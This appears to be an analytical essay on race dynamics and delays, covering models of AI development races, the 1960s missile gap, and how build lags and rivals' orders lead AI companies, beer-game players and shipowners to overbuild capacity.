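*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had found a more general danger in information. In its model, several teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

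A high μ means that skill counts for more than cutting corners. The teams also have a degree of enmity, which is 1 if a rival's success would be as bad for a team as a disaster. For two teams with an enmity of 1, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| μ | Neither team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
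| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

When a team knows only its own capability, it takes large risks if that capability is low. The winner is therefore reckless only if both teams are weak, which becomes rare as μ rises. When capabilities are public, the leader takes risks if the other team is close behind, however strong both are. Close races also become rarer as μ rises, but much more slowly.

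Armstrong and colleagues note an exception when enmity and μ are both low. With both at 0.5, for example, the risk is 67% if capabilities are public and 78% if each team knows only its own.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) changes one assumption in Armstrong and colleagues' model, so that a higher score makes a state more likely to win but doesn't guarantee it. Decisiveness is the strength of the link between score and winning. If decisiveness is 2, a lead of 0.1 gives a 55% chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives 73%. If it is 6, the same leads give 65% and 95%. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the extreme case in which any lead guarantees a win.

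In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is above 6. When a small lead gives little assurance of winning, two well-informed states gain less by taking risks, even if they are close, and both quickly become more careful. A state that knows only its own capability adjusts more slowly. If it is weak, it still takes large risks, and it wins more often than it would in a more decisive race.

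Public knowledge does little harm in this example, even at the extreme. With the same μ and enmity, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of about 49% under both kinds of knowledge. The harm is much larger when μ is high, as the table above shows.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, also find that a clear gap can restrain a race. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up.

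These results conflict less than they seem to, because the models differ in what a racer learns and whether it can respond.

| | Fudenberg and Koh | Armstrong and colleagues | Emery-Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What racers choose | Speed, at every moment | Safety, once | Safety, once |
| What better information reveals | That a rival has started to race | How capable a rival is | How capable a rival is |
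| Whether racers can respond to each other | Yes, after the lag | No | No |
| What a small lead brings | Slightly higher profit | Certain victory | A better chance of victory |
| Effect of better information | Pacing is easier to sustain | Usually more danger | More danger only if small leads decide the race |

In the first model, information deters cheating because the rival can still respond. In the other two, each side makes a single choice, so information can't deter anything and only shows the racers how close they are. An evaluator might therefore do the most good by reporting whether a company is keeping to an agreed pace, without publishing how near its rivals are. Pace and position can be hard to separate, since anyone who knows where a company started and how fast it has moved can work out where it is.

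It is unclear how decisive the AI race is. Today, a slightly better model brings a company some extra customers, which suggests low decisiveness. If the first company to automate AI research could turn a small lead into a permanent one, decisiveness would be high, and the warning from Armstrong and colleagues would matter more.

### A safety margin raises the resting level

A racer that knows its information is poor may simply plan for a stronger rival. Suppose that each side in Richardson's race adds a margin m to its estimate of the other's effort:

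x' = k(y + m) − ax + g

B does the same. Two identical racers then come to rest at (g + km)/(a − k) instead of g/(a − k), so the margin raises each side's effort by

km/(a − k)

In the worked case, each unit of margin adds 1.5 units of effort. Effort rises by more than the margin because each side actually spends the extra money, and the other side responds to that spending before adding its own margin. A margin of half a unit, or $25 billion a year, raises the resting level from 2.5 to 3.25.

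If both sides later get accurate information and drop the margin, their efforts fall back towards 2.5 without crossing it. This is overshoot without oscillation, and it can happen even if neither side reacts late.

But late information can determine the size of the margin. If A thinks B could have raised its spending by up to u units a year without A noticing, a prudent margin is uτ, and the excess is kuτ/(a − k). A longer delay can therefore raise the level at which a race settles, even where it can't make the race unstable.

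A racer that doesn't hedge also increases its effort when its rival hedges. If only A adds the half-unit margin, A's effort rises by 0.47 and B's by 0.28, because B responds to A's actual effort.

A margin that grows with the estimate is more dangerous. If each side plans for a rival 30% stronger than its best estimate, k effectively rises from 0.6 to 0.78 and the resting level from 2.5 to 4.5. If each plans for a rival more than two-thirds stronger, reaction outweighs restraint and the race escalates without limit. An AI company that planned for the highest of METR's plausible figures for Anthropic's acceleration, instead of the central one, would add a margin of about 50%.

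### The missile gap

The American "missile gap" is the best-known case of arming against an overestimated rival. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was ahead, or soon would be, in intercontinental ballistic missiles. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the belief by boasting that factories were turning out missiles like sausages. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the US Air Force privately estimated by 1957 that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. Other officials expected fewer. Robert McNamara, who became defense secretary in 1961, recalled in WGBH's interview *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that the controversy arose from rival estimates by the Air Force and the CIA.

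In June 1961 the official US estimate was still 50 to 100 Soviet ICBM launchers. In September, with the help of satellite photographs, intelligence agencies cut it to between 10 and 25. Emery-Xu and colleagues put the actual numbers that year at 4 Soviet missiles and 40 American ones.

The American government kept approving new missiles after the false estimate was corrected in September 1961. By 1965 the United States had over 1,000 ICBMs, only some of which were already on order at the time of the correction. The error may explain why the build-up started so urgently, but it can't have been the only reason for it.

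In a San Francisco speech in September 1967, McNamara said that planners had to be conservative about both Soviet capabilities and Soviet intentions, and that security depended on "assuming a worst plausible case" (McNamara, 1967, *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech by Sec. of Defense Robert McNamara*). He applied this rule to 1961, when the Soviet force was small but Soviet industry could have enlarged it greatly within a few years. Washington couldn't rule this out, so the United States insured against it by building more missiles. McNamara said it would have needed fewer if it had known Soviet plans.

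The correction of September 1961 lowered the estimate of y in the equation, but not m. Satellites could show how many launchers the Soviet Union had, but not how many it would build by the time new American missiles were ready. The longer a missile takes to order and build, the further ahead planners have to look and the larger the margin they need.

Other documents confirm that the Pentagon planned this way. *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War*, a study of McNamara's thinking, describes how planners sized US forces against the high and low ends of the intelligence estimates. *Recommended FY67 71 SRF*, a transcript of a McNamara memorandum on strategic forces, considers a Soviet threat worse than the intelligence agencies expected.

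None of this establishes how much of the arsenal was due to hedging. McNamara was explaining earlier decisions six years later, in a speech in which he also argued against a large missile defense. *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (U.S. Department of Defense, 1967) records his warning that the Soviet Union would respond to such a defense by adding missiles, which he called an "action-reaction phenomenon". His account of unnecessary building supported that argument. Pressure from the Air Force and Congress could also have produced a large force, and that pressure belongs in the term g in Richardson's equations.

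The speech's figures don't prove an excess either. McNamara said that US forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and that 400 of them could destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of its industry. But the force had to be large enough to do that damage after a surprise attack, so the strategy required some of the weapons beyond those 400.

The strategist Albert Wohlstetter replied in 1974 that US forecasts from the 1960s had mostly been too low, so a habit of exaggerating the threat could not have driven the arms race. Mid-decade official records support his point about the forecasts. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* raised the estimate of Soviet launchers for fiscal year 1968 from 514–582 to 600–700. Even the revised estimate was low. *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity* (2016), the text of a 1968 news broadcast, cites McNamara's last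 annual report to Congress, which said that the Soviet Union had more than doubled its land-based ICBMs in a year, to over 700.

According to a newspaper article from the period, *Russia Rushes ICBMs, U.S. Studies Own Pace*, McNamara had been saying that the American advantage of three or four to one would last for the foreseeable future. As Soviet deployment sped up, he would promise only a "substantial" advantage.

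Wohlstetter's evidence rules out constant overestimation, but it doesn't refute McNamara's account of 1961. A planner whose forecast is too low can still build too much if the added margin is larger than the error. For example, if the forecast is 200 launchers short and the planner adds a margin of 300, the force is 100 larger than it would have been with accurate information. The American build-up depended on the forecasts and margins in use when the government ordered the missiles, mostly in the early 1960s, but the official records above show errors from a few years later.

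The American lead over actual Soviet forces was large in 1965 but had nearly disappeared by the end of the decade. The United States kept its supposed excess, and the Soviet Union caught up. The American build-up may have been part of the reason, just as B's effort rises when only A hedges. The missile gap is therefore good evidence that planners hedge and that a better count of a rival's forces doesn't necessarily stop them. It is weaker evidence of overshoot, because the claim that the United States would have built less with accurate information rests largely on McNamara's word.

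Planners can also hedge by developing a system without deploying it. In the memorandum on strategic forces, McNamara proposed spending about $115 million in fiscal year 1967 to develop devices that would help missiles get through a Soviet defense. The Pentagon would deploy them only if needed, "within intelligence lead times", meaning it expected to see a Soviet defense coming early enough to respond. This costs much less than deploying everything in advance, but it works only if the warning leaves enough time to build.

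## Data-center orders placed years ahead

American planners in the 1960s ordered missiles to counter the force they expected the Soviet Union to have years later. AI companies also order data centers based on forecasts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company has to arrange compute years before it knows how much revenue that compute will bring in, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). A company can end up with too much capacity if, during the build lag, L, it loses track of what it has already ordered, growth slows, or rivals order capacity for the same customers.

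### From land to first use

Suppose a company decides today to build a one-gigawatt data center in the United States. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Computing hardware accounts for $30 billion of that, and the land, building, cooling and electrical equipment for the other $14 billion.

Power usually takes longest to obtain. *How long does it take to power a data center*, in Electrical Contractor, gives an average wait of four years from requesting a utility connection to receiving power, up from 12 to 18 months in 2022. The utility has to study the load, plan transmission upgrades, get approvals, buy equipment, and build lines and a substation. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) uses 2.5 to 5 years depending on the state, but these figures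 come from the queues for new power plants, used as a stand-in for data centers. Transformers and high-voltage circuit breakers often have backlogs of several years.

The company could generate its own power instead. A gas turbine takes at least three years to arrive, and suppliers quote waits of four to seven years. Newkirk and colleagues assume a gas plant takes about four years in all, including 40 to 42 months of construction that partly overlaps with the wait for turbines. Solar panels with batteries take two years but cost more. In West Texas, power from the cheaper of two solar designs costs 27 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 5.5 cents for grid power in Houston.

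Waiting is also expensive, because 100,000 H100 chips rented at $2.40 per chip-hour would earn about $2.1 billion a year. When Newkirk and colleagues count that lost income, solar with batteries becomes the cheapest of their options in 85% of US locations, or about 55% if a gas plant could be ready in three years. The build lag is therefore partly a choice, since a company in a hurry will pay to shorten it.

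Permits can hold up a site at any stage. *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion* (Bryant, 2026) describes a New Mexico project where a gas pipeline ran into permit trouble. In response, Oracle, the future tenant, issued a force majeure notice, claiming that events outside its control excused it from some obligations. Even if Oracle could defer rent, it still seemed to owe some payments to the project's lenders.

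The building's shell takes 18 to 24 months to construct. Epoch AI assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, for fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network. Servers come last, and according to Bryant, Amazon's managers have said the company typically buys them "a few months" before a data center opens.

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, far less than the six it would take to wait four years for power and then spend two building a shell. Epoch AI counts from when land clearing or construction becomes visible, and a company may have spent years arranging power before then. A company can also rent from a developer that already has a power connection and permits. At New Carlisle, the first buildings opened 16 months after land clearing began, but two years after Amazon's staff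 visited the site. Two years is therefore a reasonable L for the first buildings on a well-prepared site, but a site that joins the queue for grid power today may need four or more.

Larger orders take longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that renting a modest number of chips involves almost no wait, buying up to $1 billion worth takes half a year, building a $3 billion data center takes one to two years, and building a $10–30 billion site takes two to three. An investment of $300 billion might require new chip factories, which take four to five years. Each tenfold increase in scale therefore adds about a year. Some projects are faster, though. xAI built its first Colossus cluster, with over 100,000 chips, in 122 days.

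The power capacity of the world's largest data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that continues, a site that takes two years to build will need more than five times the capacity of today's largest to be the largest when it opens.

### When the money becomes hard to recover

A data-center owner commits most of the money late in the project. An owner that abandons a one-gigawatt site after finishing the building but before ordering servers has spent about $14 billion of the $44 billion total. It can probably recover part of that, since a site with a power connection is valuable while power is scarce. Buying the servers puts the other $30 billion at risk. Chips are easier to move than buildings, but they lose value as better ones appear.

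As soon as a company signs a data-center lease, the money it has committed can be hard to recover. This matters most for OpenAI and Anthropic, which own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Google and Meta own theirs. From January to mid-October 2026, companies across the industry signed slightly under $1 trillion of non-cancellable data-center leases, according to *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026).

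The November amendment to Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing includes $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for compute. About $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026, and about half of the total is due after 2030. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains that these obligations differ greatly in how binding they are. Some are minimum payments, some fall under contracts that either side can end, and others depend on future deliveries.

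Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes two more arrangements. Anthropic leases racks of Google's TPU chips from a company that was set up for that purpose and borrowed $34.5 billion to buy the racks. They will sit in data centers that Fluidstack, a cloud company, leases at sites such as Lake Mariner.

| Arrangement | Example | Length | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owned site | Amazon's New Carlisle campus | No fixed end | Stop building, sell, or rent to others |
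| Building lease | Fluidstack at Lake Mariner, for Anthropic's use | Ten years, with two optional five-year extensions | If Fluidstack defaults, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or fund a termination payment |
| Chip lease | Over 1 GW of TPU systems for Anthropic | Five years | If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks |
| Chip-capacity commitment | $125–150 billion of TPU capacity for Anthropic | Deliveries from 2028 to 2031 | Amount depends on delivery, prices and other conditions |
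| Cloud contract with a minimum | Anthropic with Google, Amazon and Microsoft | To 2033, 2036 and 2033 | Anthropic can leave only after a serious breach that the supplier fails to fix |
| Cloud contract with a notice period | Anthropic with SpaceX, up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Either side can leave on 90 days' notice once initial periods end in early 2027 |

*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports from an amended filing that Anthropic has agreed to minimum payments to three cloud suppliers. Google's minimum is $121.3 billion, Amazon's is $110 billion and Microsoft's is $44.9 billion. Anthropic owes these minimums whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as the suppliers deliver it. Late delivery therefore postpones the bills but does not necessarily cancel them. Anthropic has more protection in its $44.6 billion deal with the London startup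 Nscale, which it may be able to leave without liability if Nscale misses its deadlines, according to Bryant.

The SpaceX contracts look almost as large as the Google minimum, but they commit Anthropic to much less. They cost about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity, and once the initial periods are over, Anthropic could leave by paying about three months' fees, or $9 billion. Adding up headline commitments therefore greatly overstates how much compute a company must pay for if its plans change.

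Anthropic's customers have made far fewer commitments to it. Most of its revenue comes from usage charges, and many contracts let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. The company has begun offering discounts for multi-year contracts with fixed minimums, which would shift some of the risk to customers.

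### Ordering without counting the pipeline

The pipeline is capacity that a company has ordered or is building but can't use yet. Suppose a company looks only at its present shortfall, u, which is the capacity it wants minus the capacity it has running. It orders at a pace that would close that shortfall in T years, so its orders are u/T gigawatts a year. What arrives today is what it ordered L years ago, so

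u'(t) = −u(t−L)/T

This is the equation for a quantity that corrects itself late, which appeared earlier in the race with delayed restraint, and the same thresholds apply. The company overshoots when

L/T > 1/e ≈ 0.37

and its swings grow wider each time when

L/T > π/2 ≈ 1.57

The table shows what happens when a company suddenly needs 10 GW more than it has, with nothing on order and a build lag of two years. It compares three ordering speeds, with and without counting capacity already on order.

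| T, years | L/T | Ignoring the pipeline | Counting the whole pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.33 | No overshoot; 5.1 GW still missing after five years | No overshoot; 6.1 GW still missing after five years |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.8 GW too much after about seven years, then fading swings | No overshoot; 3.7 GW still missing after five years |
| 1 | 2 | 15 GW too much after five years, then growing swings | No overshoot; 0.5 GW still missing after five years |

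With T = 1, the company, which wants 10 GW, orders that amount in the first year and again in the second, because nothing has arrived and the shortfall looks the same. It orders another 5 GW in the third year while the first deliveries close the gap, bringing its total orders to 25 GW.

In the equation, the company then sheds its surplus, also with a two-year delay, until it is 21 GW short in the ninth year. In practice it can't place negative orders, so it can only stop buying and let old chips wear out, or sell some. If no chips wore out or were sold, the surplus would stay at 15 GW. The overshoot is therefore a more dependable prediction than the swings that follow.

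A company that ignores the orders already in its pipeline can avoid overshoot only by closing its shortfall slowly. With L = 2, T must be at least 5.4 years. Few AI companies would accept that pace, since half the shortfall would remain after five years.

Counting the pipeline solves the problem. Let P be the capacity on order and v = u − P the part of the shortfall that the company has not yet ordered. If it orders at a rate of v/T, a delivery reduces u and P equally and leaves v alone. Only new orders change v, so

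v' = −v/T

The delay no longer appears in the equation. The unordered part shrinks smoothly towards zero without crossing it, so total orders never exceed 10 GW, whatever L is. The company still waits two years for its first delivery, but it can now order as fast as it likes without buying too much.

Counting part of the pipeline helps a good deal. A company might do so because it expects some suppliers to be late. If it counts a fraction f, its rate of ordering, o, follows

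o' = −(f/T)·o − ((1−f)/T)·o(t−L)

The first term restrains orders immediately, and the second restrains them after a delay of L years. When f is at least one half, the immediate restraint is at least as strong as the delayed one, so the swings can't grow at any build lag. With L = 2, T = 1 and f = 0.5, the company buys about 13.8 GW instead of 25. It still overshoots by 38% because the orders it didn't count also arrive.

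Anthropic and Amazon probably don't forget orders of this size, since their finance departments have to report them. The rule without a pipeline fits better when the orders are someone else's. An investor who sees high rents for chips may fund a new data center without knowing how many others are on the way. An industry can therefore behave like a company that ignores its pipeline, even if every company in it tracks its own orders carefully.

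### When growth slows after the order

A company that counts the capacity it already has on order when placing new orders avoids overshoot only if its target stays fixed. Suppose a company needs 1 GW now, expects its needs to grow 2.5-fold a year, and builds sites that take two years to finish. It orders enough to have 6.25 GW when the new sites open. If its needs grow only 1.8-fold a year, it will need 3.24 GW at that point, so it will have 1.93 times the capacity it needs.

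If a company plans for yearly growth of G and gets g, it ends up with

(G/g)^L

times the capacity it needs. If nothing more arrives, its needs catch up after a further

L·(ln G/ln g − 1)

years, or about 1.1 in this example. Nothing oscillates, and the company's use of compute never falls. The surplus comes entirely from a wrong forecast.

The company would end up with a surplus even if it noticed the slowdown at once. If it orders continuously and growth slows tomorrow, everything due in the next two years is already on order, so the surplus builds up over those two years. The company can then stop ordering for about 13 months, except to replace old chips. A supplier's orders would drop almost to nothing while customers' use of compute was still rising by 80% a year.

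A company that keeps forecasting 2.5-fold growth fares worse. Its capacity stays at 1.93 times its needs until it corrects the growth rate it assumes, even if it starts each forecast from the latest, lower-than-expected level of demand.

Growth of 2.5-fold a year is a realistic starting point. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown at about that rate since 2024. When sales grow steadily for long enough, the total stock of chips grows at the same rate. The figure of 1.8 is invented, but growth must slow eventually, since growing 2.5-fold a year would multiply capacity almost a hundredfold in five years. Epoch AI saw some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they were not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before sales of Nvidia's new Rubin chips began.

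Growth estimates can go out of date in the time it takes to build a data center. Quarterly additions to the stock of AI compute grew roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI, using data from January 2026, estimated that the total stock had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimated that it tripled in 2025. A company that planned two years ahead for 3.3-fold annual growth, but whose needs grew 2.5-fold a year, would have 1.74 times the capacity it needed and would take about seven months to absorb the surplus. The 3.3-fold rate describes the total stock and includes the surge of 2023, while the 2.5-fold rate describes new sales from 2024, so the gap between them overstates how suddenly growth slowed.

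Chip sales may also understate demand, because they are limited by what factories can deliver. If buyers wanted sixfold growth throughout and suppliers managed 2.5-fold, the slowdown in sales caused no overshoot, because an overshoot requires the need for compute to grow more slowly than capacity.

Better hardware can leave a company with too much computing power even while customers ask for more work. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore do about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier. A company that forecasts demand correctly but assumes that the work done per unit will stay the same will order too much.

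Companies know that growth may be lower than they hope. Anthropic expects its revenue growth to decline over time, according to its filing. Amodei said the company plans its compute around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, so that it can still pay its bills if demand falls short. If that scenario were 1.8-fold growth a year and needs grew 2.5-fold a year, Anthropic would have 52% of the capacity it could use after two years. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) notes that too much capacity erodes a company's margins, while too little sends its customers to rivals.

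A standard rule for ordering under uncertainty shows how cautious an order at the 10th percentile is. Let an idle gigawatt cost c and a missing gigawatt cost m in lost profit. The best order is then the level that demand has probability m/(m + c) of falling below. The 10th percentile is the best order only if c = 9m, meaning an idle gigawatt costs nine times as much as a missing one. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic made a little over two dollars of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026. On that ratio alone, a missing dollar of compute loses about a dollar of profit and an idle one wastes a dollar, which would put the best order near the middle of the forecasts. Anthropic's caution makes more sense if too many idle gigawatts could bankrupt it, while a shortage would only slow it down.

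### When several companies order for the same shortage

Suppose customers need 10 GW more data-center capacity than the industry has, and each of five companies expects to win 40% of that extra demand. Each orders 4 GW, so together they build 20 GW, twice the extra capacity customers need.

The industry overbuilds in this example because the companies' expected market shares add up to 200%, even though each company counts its own pipeline correctly and demand grows as expected. If N companies each expect a share s, the industry builds N·s times the capacity needed to cover the shortage. Orders would match the shortage if each company expected an equal share of 20%, but a company that believes its next model will beat its rivals' has a reason to expect more.

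If the companies could see one another's orders immediately, they might stop at 10 GW. The first two would order 4 GW each, the third would order the remaining 2 GW, and the others would order nothing. The doubling happens only if all five commit before they can see the others' orders. At New Carlisle, about nine months passed between the Amazon staff's visit and the start of land clearing, the first step visible by satellite. Local officials and utilities knew sooner, but rivals may not have.

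A company can know about other sites without knowing how much capacity they will provide. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues forecast that the world will add 50 GW of data-center capacity in 2027, but they report that the investor Brad Gerstner expected only about 25 GW. Bryant cites a market-research firm's finding that half of the large projects announced for 2026 had not broken ground by October. A company that tried to subtract its rivals' future capacity from the shortage could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

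It might also decide not to subtract anything. A company that expects its early, visible commitment to deter rivals will order first and leave them to cut back, but if all five reason this way, none of them cuts back. A company can also reasonably hope that someone else's project will fail or that it can take over a weaker rival's customers.

Amodei's low-growth planning gives some protection here, because a cautious forecast of a company's own demand should allow for customers lost to rivals. But all five companies can still build too much if they forecast total demand cautiously and their own shares too optimistically.

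### Reselling, reassigning and staging capacity

Unlike a country with too many missiles, an AI company with too much compute can rent out the surplus. SpaceX, which trains its Grok models in its Colossus data centers, agreed in May 2026 to rent some of that capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 (Willison, 2026, quoting SpaceX's filing; Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026). By October, later agreements had raised the possible total to $120.5 billion.

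The deal, which SpaceX made while compute was scarce, is good evidence that one company's spare capacity can meet another's shortage. Resale is much less useful when growth slows for everyone or when five companies have all built too much, because the likely buyers have surpluses of their own. Rents then fall until new users appear. Suppose that halving the rent doubles use. The owners in the earlier example could then rent out all 20 GW, but their revenue would only equal what 10 GW brought in at the old rent. Even with all the chips in use, they would have built more than they would have chosen with current information.

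A short notice period shifts the risk of unused capacity from the tenant to the data center's owner. If Anthropic gives up its SpaceX capacity on 90 days' notice, SpaceX has to find another tenant or use the chips itself.

A developer can also move compute between serving customers and research. According to Kahn's figures, Anthropic spent several times as much on compute for research as on compute for serving customers in the first half of 2026. If sales are lower than expected, research can probably use the spare compute. Software that Anthropic built to run its work on several kinds of chip and in several clouds makes this easier.

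In *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI*, Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) see no natural limit to reasoning models' demand for compute. Demand from earlier uses, such as video streaming, levelled off once people had as much as they wanted, but reasoning models can keep improving with more compute, both in training and in use. This is a reason to expect that research could absorb almost any surplus computing capacity.

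The argument is persuasive that a company could find worthwhile work for every chip, but weaker on whether it could cover the rent. Its proponents accept that continued improvement takes exponentially growing investment, so each further gain costs more than the last. Research also brings in no revenue until it leads to a better product, while Anthropic must make its minimum payments regardless. This flexibility could also make the race worse, because a company whose sales fall short might use its spare chips to train its next model sooner, and its rivals would then face a stronger competitor.

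Building in stages limits the damage because a company can reconsider between stages. Epoch AI expects investors to prefer this approach, perhaps expanding compute tenfold at a time and checking the returns before going further. The TPU lease also proceeds in stages, with lenders releasing their money in about 16 installments over a little more than a year, as the racks arrive.

The benefit depends on how late the company can make its largest payments. Suppose it starts its buildings two years ahead but orders chips only six months ahead, and growth slows from 2.5-fold to 1.8-fold as before. It then has 93% more building space than it needs but only 18% more chips. At Epoch AI's prices, the surplus costs about $18 billion per gigawatt needed, compared with $41 billion if the company had ordered everything two years ahead.

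Shorter commitments also reduce overbuying by companies that ignore their pipelines. With T = 1, such a company buys 150% too much when the lag is two years, but only about 4% too much when it is six months. These benefits assume that chips are available at six months' notice. If chips become the scarcest item, companies will have to reserve them earlier, and the longer lag will apply to more of the cost.

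A buyer that takes delivery in stages does not always have the right to stop. The installments on the TPU lease keep the lenders' exposure in line with the value of the racks, but Anthropic has committed to lease the systems for five years. Its minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft also come due as the capacity arrives, and it owes them even if it no longer needs the compute.

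## Overbuilding in other industries with long construction times

A buyer that accounts for what it already has on order can wait years for delivery without buying too much. Whether buyers do this is an empirical question, as is how much of an industry's overbuilding comes from delay rather than from competition, bad forecasts or easy credit.

### The beer game

In *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, Sterman (1987) studied ordering with the Beer Distribution Game, a board game that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had used to teach managers for nearly three decades. Four players run a supply chain of a retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week they ship beer to the customer below them and order more from the supplier above, except the factory, which brews its own. Orders take three or four weeks to arrive, or longer if the supplier has run out. A case in stock costs 50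 cents a week and an unfilled order costs $1. The players may not discuss their plans, and only the retailer sees consumer demand.

Customers' orders changed only once, rising from 4 to 8 cases a week in the fifth week. Retailers' orders peaked at an average of 15 cases a week, wholesalers' at 19, distributors' at 27 and factories' at 32. Shortages turned into surpluses, and orders then collapsed. The average team's costs were $2,028. A simple ordering rule with the same delays and limited information would have cost $204, so the delays alone accounted for little of the teams' costs.

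Sterman fitted a rule of this kind to each player's orders. The average player ordered about a quarter of the remaining gap every week but counted only 34% of the beer already on its way. Only five of the 44 players counted more than two-thirds. Under the order rule for data centers, a buyer with these average values and a fixed four-week wait would buy about 21% too much, and its swings would fade. The chain made the overordering much worse because each player treated the exaggerated orders from below as real demand.

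Two of the factories show the effect of counting beer already in production. One ignored all of it. When its distributor's orders rose from 4 to 20 cases, the factory raised its own orders to 50 and ended up with 69 cases in stock. The other factory counted all the beer it had in production, and although its distributor's orders rose more, from 4 to 50 cases, its own orders rose only 85% as much as the distributor's.

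After each game, Sterman asked the players to sketch what customers had ordered. Most drew a large rise and fall, and few blamed their own decisions. A supplier several steps from the final customer can easily make this mistake. Sterman found that swings in American industry were also larger further from the consumer. Between 1947 and 1987, output of materials typically deviated from its trend by 10%, and output of consumer goods by 6%. In AI, the makers of chip-making equipment are in the position of the game's factory, with several companies between them and the people who use the models.

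The experiment is limited because players bet $1 each and had about 90 minutes, while a company has planners and much more at stake. Sterman also discarded 37 of 48 games because of bookkeeping errors. The games with the largest swings had slightly more of these errors, so the published averages probably understate the swings.

Sterman thought the more likely problem for real managers was that they don't know about their competitors' orders, as in commercial construction, machine tools and electronic components. He did not believe that they forget their own. The beer game can't test whether competitors' orders are the problem because, unlike shipowners, its teams don't sell to the same customers.

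### Shipowners and their rivals' orders

Dry-bulk ships carry cargoes such as coal, iron ore and grain. A new one usually takes two to four years to arrive, so when trade picks up, owners compete for cargoes with the ships they already have. Greenwood and Hanson (2015), in *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment*, found that when earnings are high, owners pay high prices for used ships and order many new ones, and that low returns follow.

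Greenwood and Hanson attribute this to two errors by shipowners. Owners expect a change in demand to last longer than it does, and they partly overlook how many ships their competitors will build in response to it. By their estimates, modest errors of this kind are enough to cause large excess swings in prices and investment.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a surge in trade would raise each ship's earnings by $12,000 a day if nobody built any ships. Every 1% added to the fleet reduces that gain by $1,000 a day. Shipyards also raise their prices as they get busier, by the equivalent of $500 a day per ship for every 1% of the fleet ordered. Owners keep ordering until the extra cost of a ship equals the extra earnings they expect from it.

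- If they foresee all the new ships, they enlarge the fleet by 8%. Each ship earns an extra $4,000, which just covers its extra cost.
- If each owner counts only half of the new ships, they enlarge the fleet by 12%. They expect an extra $6,000, pay for it, and get nothing.

Demand matches the forecast in both cases, and owners can make the mistake without cheap credit. The delay matters because owners can't see the mistake until the ships arrive. If ships arrived immediately, owners would see earnings fall with each delivery and stop ordering at 8%.

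Shipbrokers track orders for new ships, so ignorance of rivals' orders is a poor explanation for overbuilding in shipping. Owners can look up how many ships are on order, but Greenwood and Hanson argue that they still give this number too little weight. Publishing every AI company's data-center orders might therefore reduce overbuilding less than one would hope.

### Longer waits can reduce ordering

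Kalouptsidi (2014), in *Time to Build and Fluctuations in Bulk Shipping*, found that shorter construction times make shipping investment more volatile. Kalouptsidi used the prices of secondhand ships to estimate what a ship was worth to its owner under different conditions, then compared three versions of the industry. In the first, construction takes longer when the yards are busy, as it does in reality. In the second, it always takes the same time, and in the third, it takes none. Moving from the first version to the third lowers prices but significantly raises both the level and the volatility of investment.

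This is probably because an owner who faces a long wait has to consider whether the boom will outlast it. A boom with a 30% chance of ending each year has a 70% chance of outlasting a one-year wait but only a 34% chance of outlasting a three-year wait. Consistent with this, *Optimal investment timing in the dry bulk shipping sector* (Gkochari, 2015) finds, using data from 2000 to 2013, that a smaller improvement in the market is enough to make ordering a large dry-bulk ship worthwhile when there are no construction delays.

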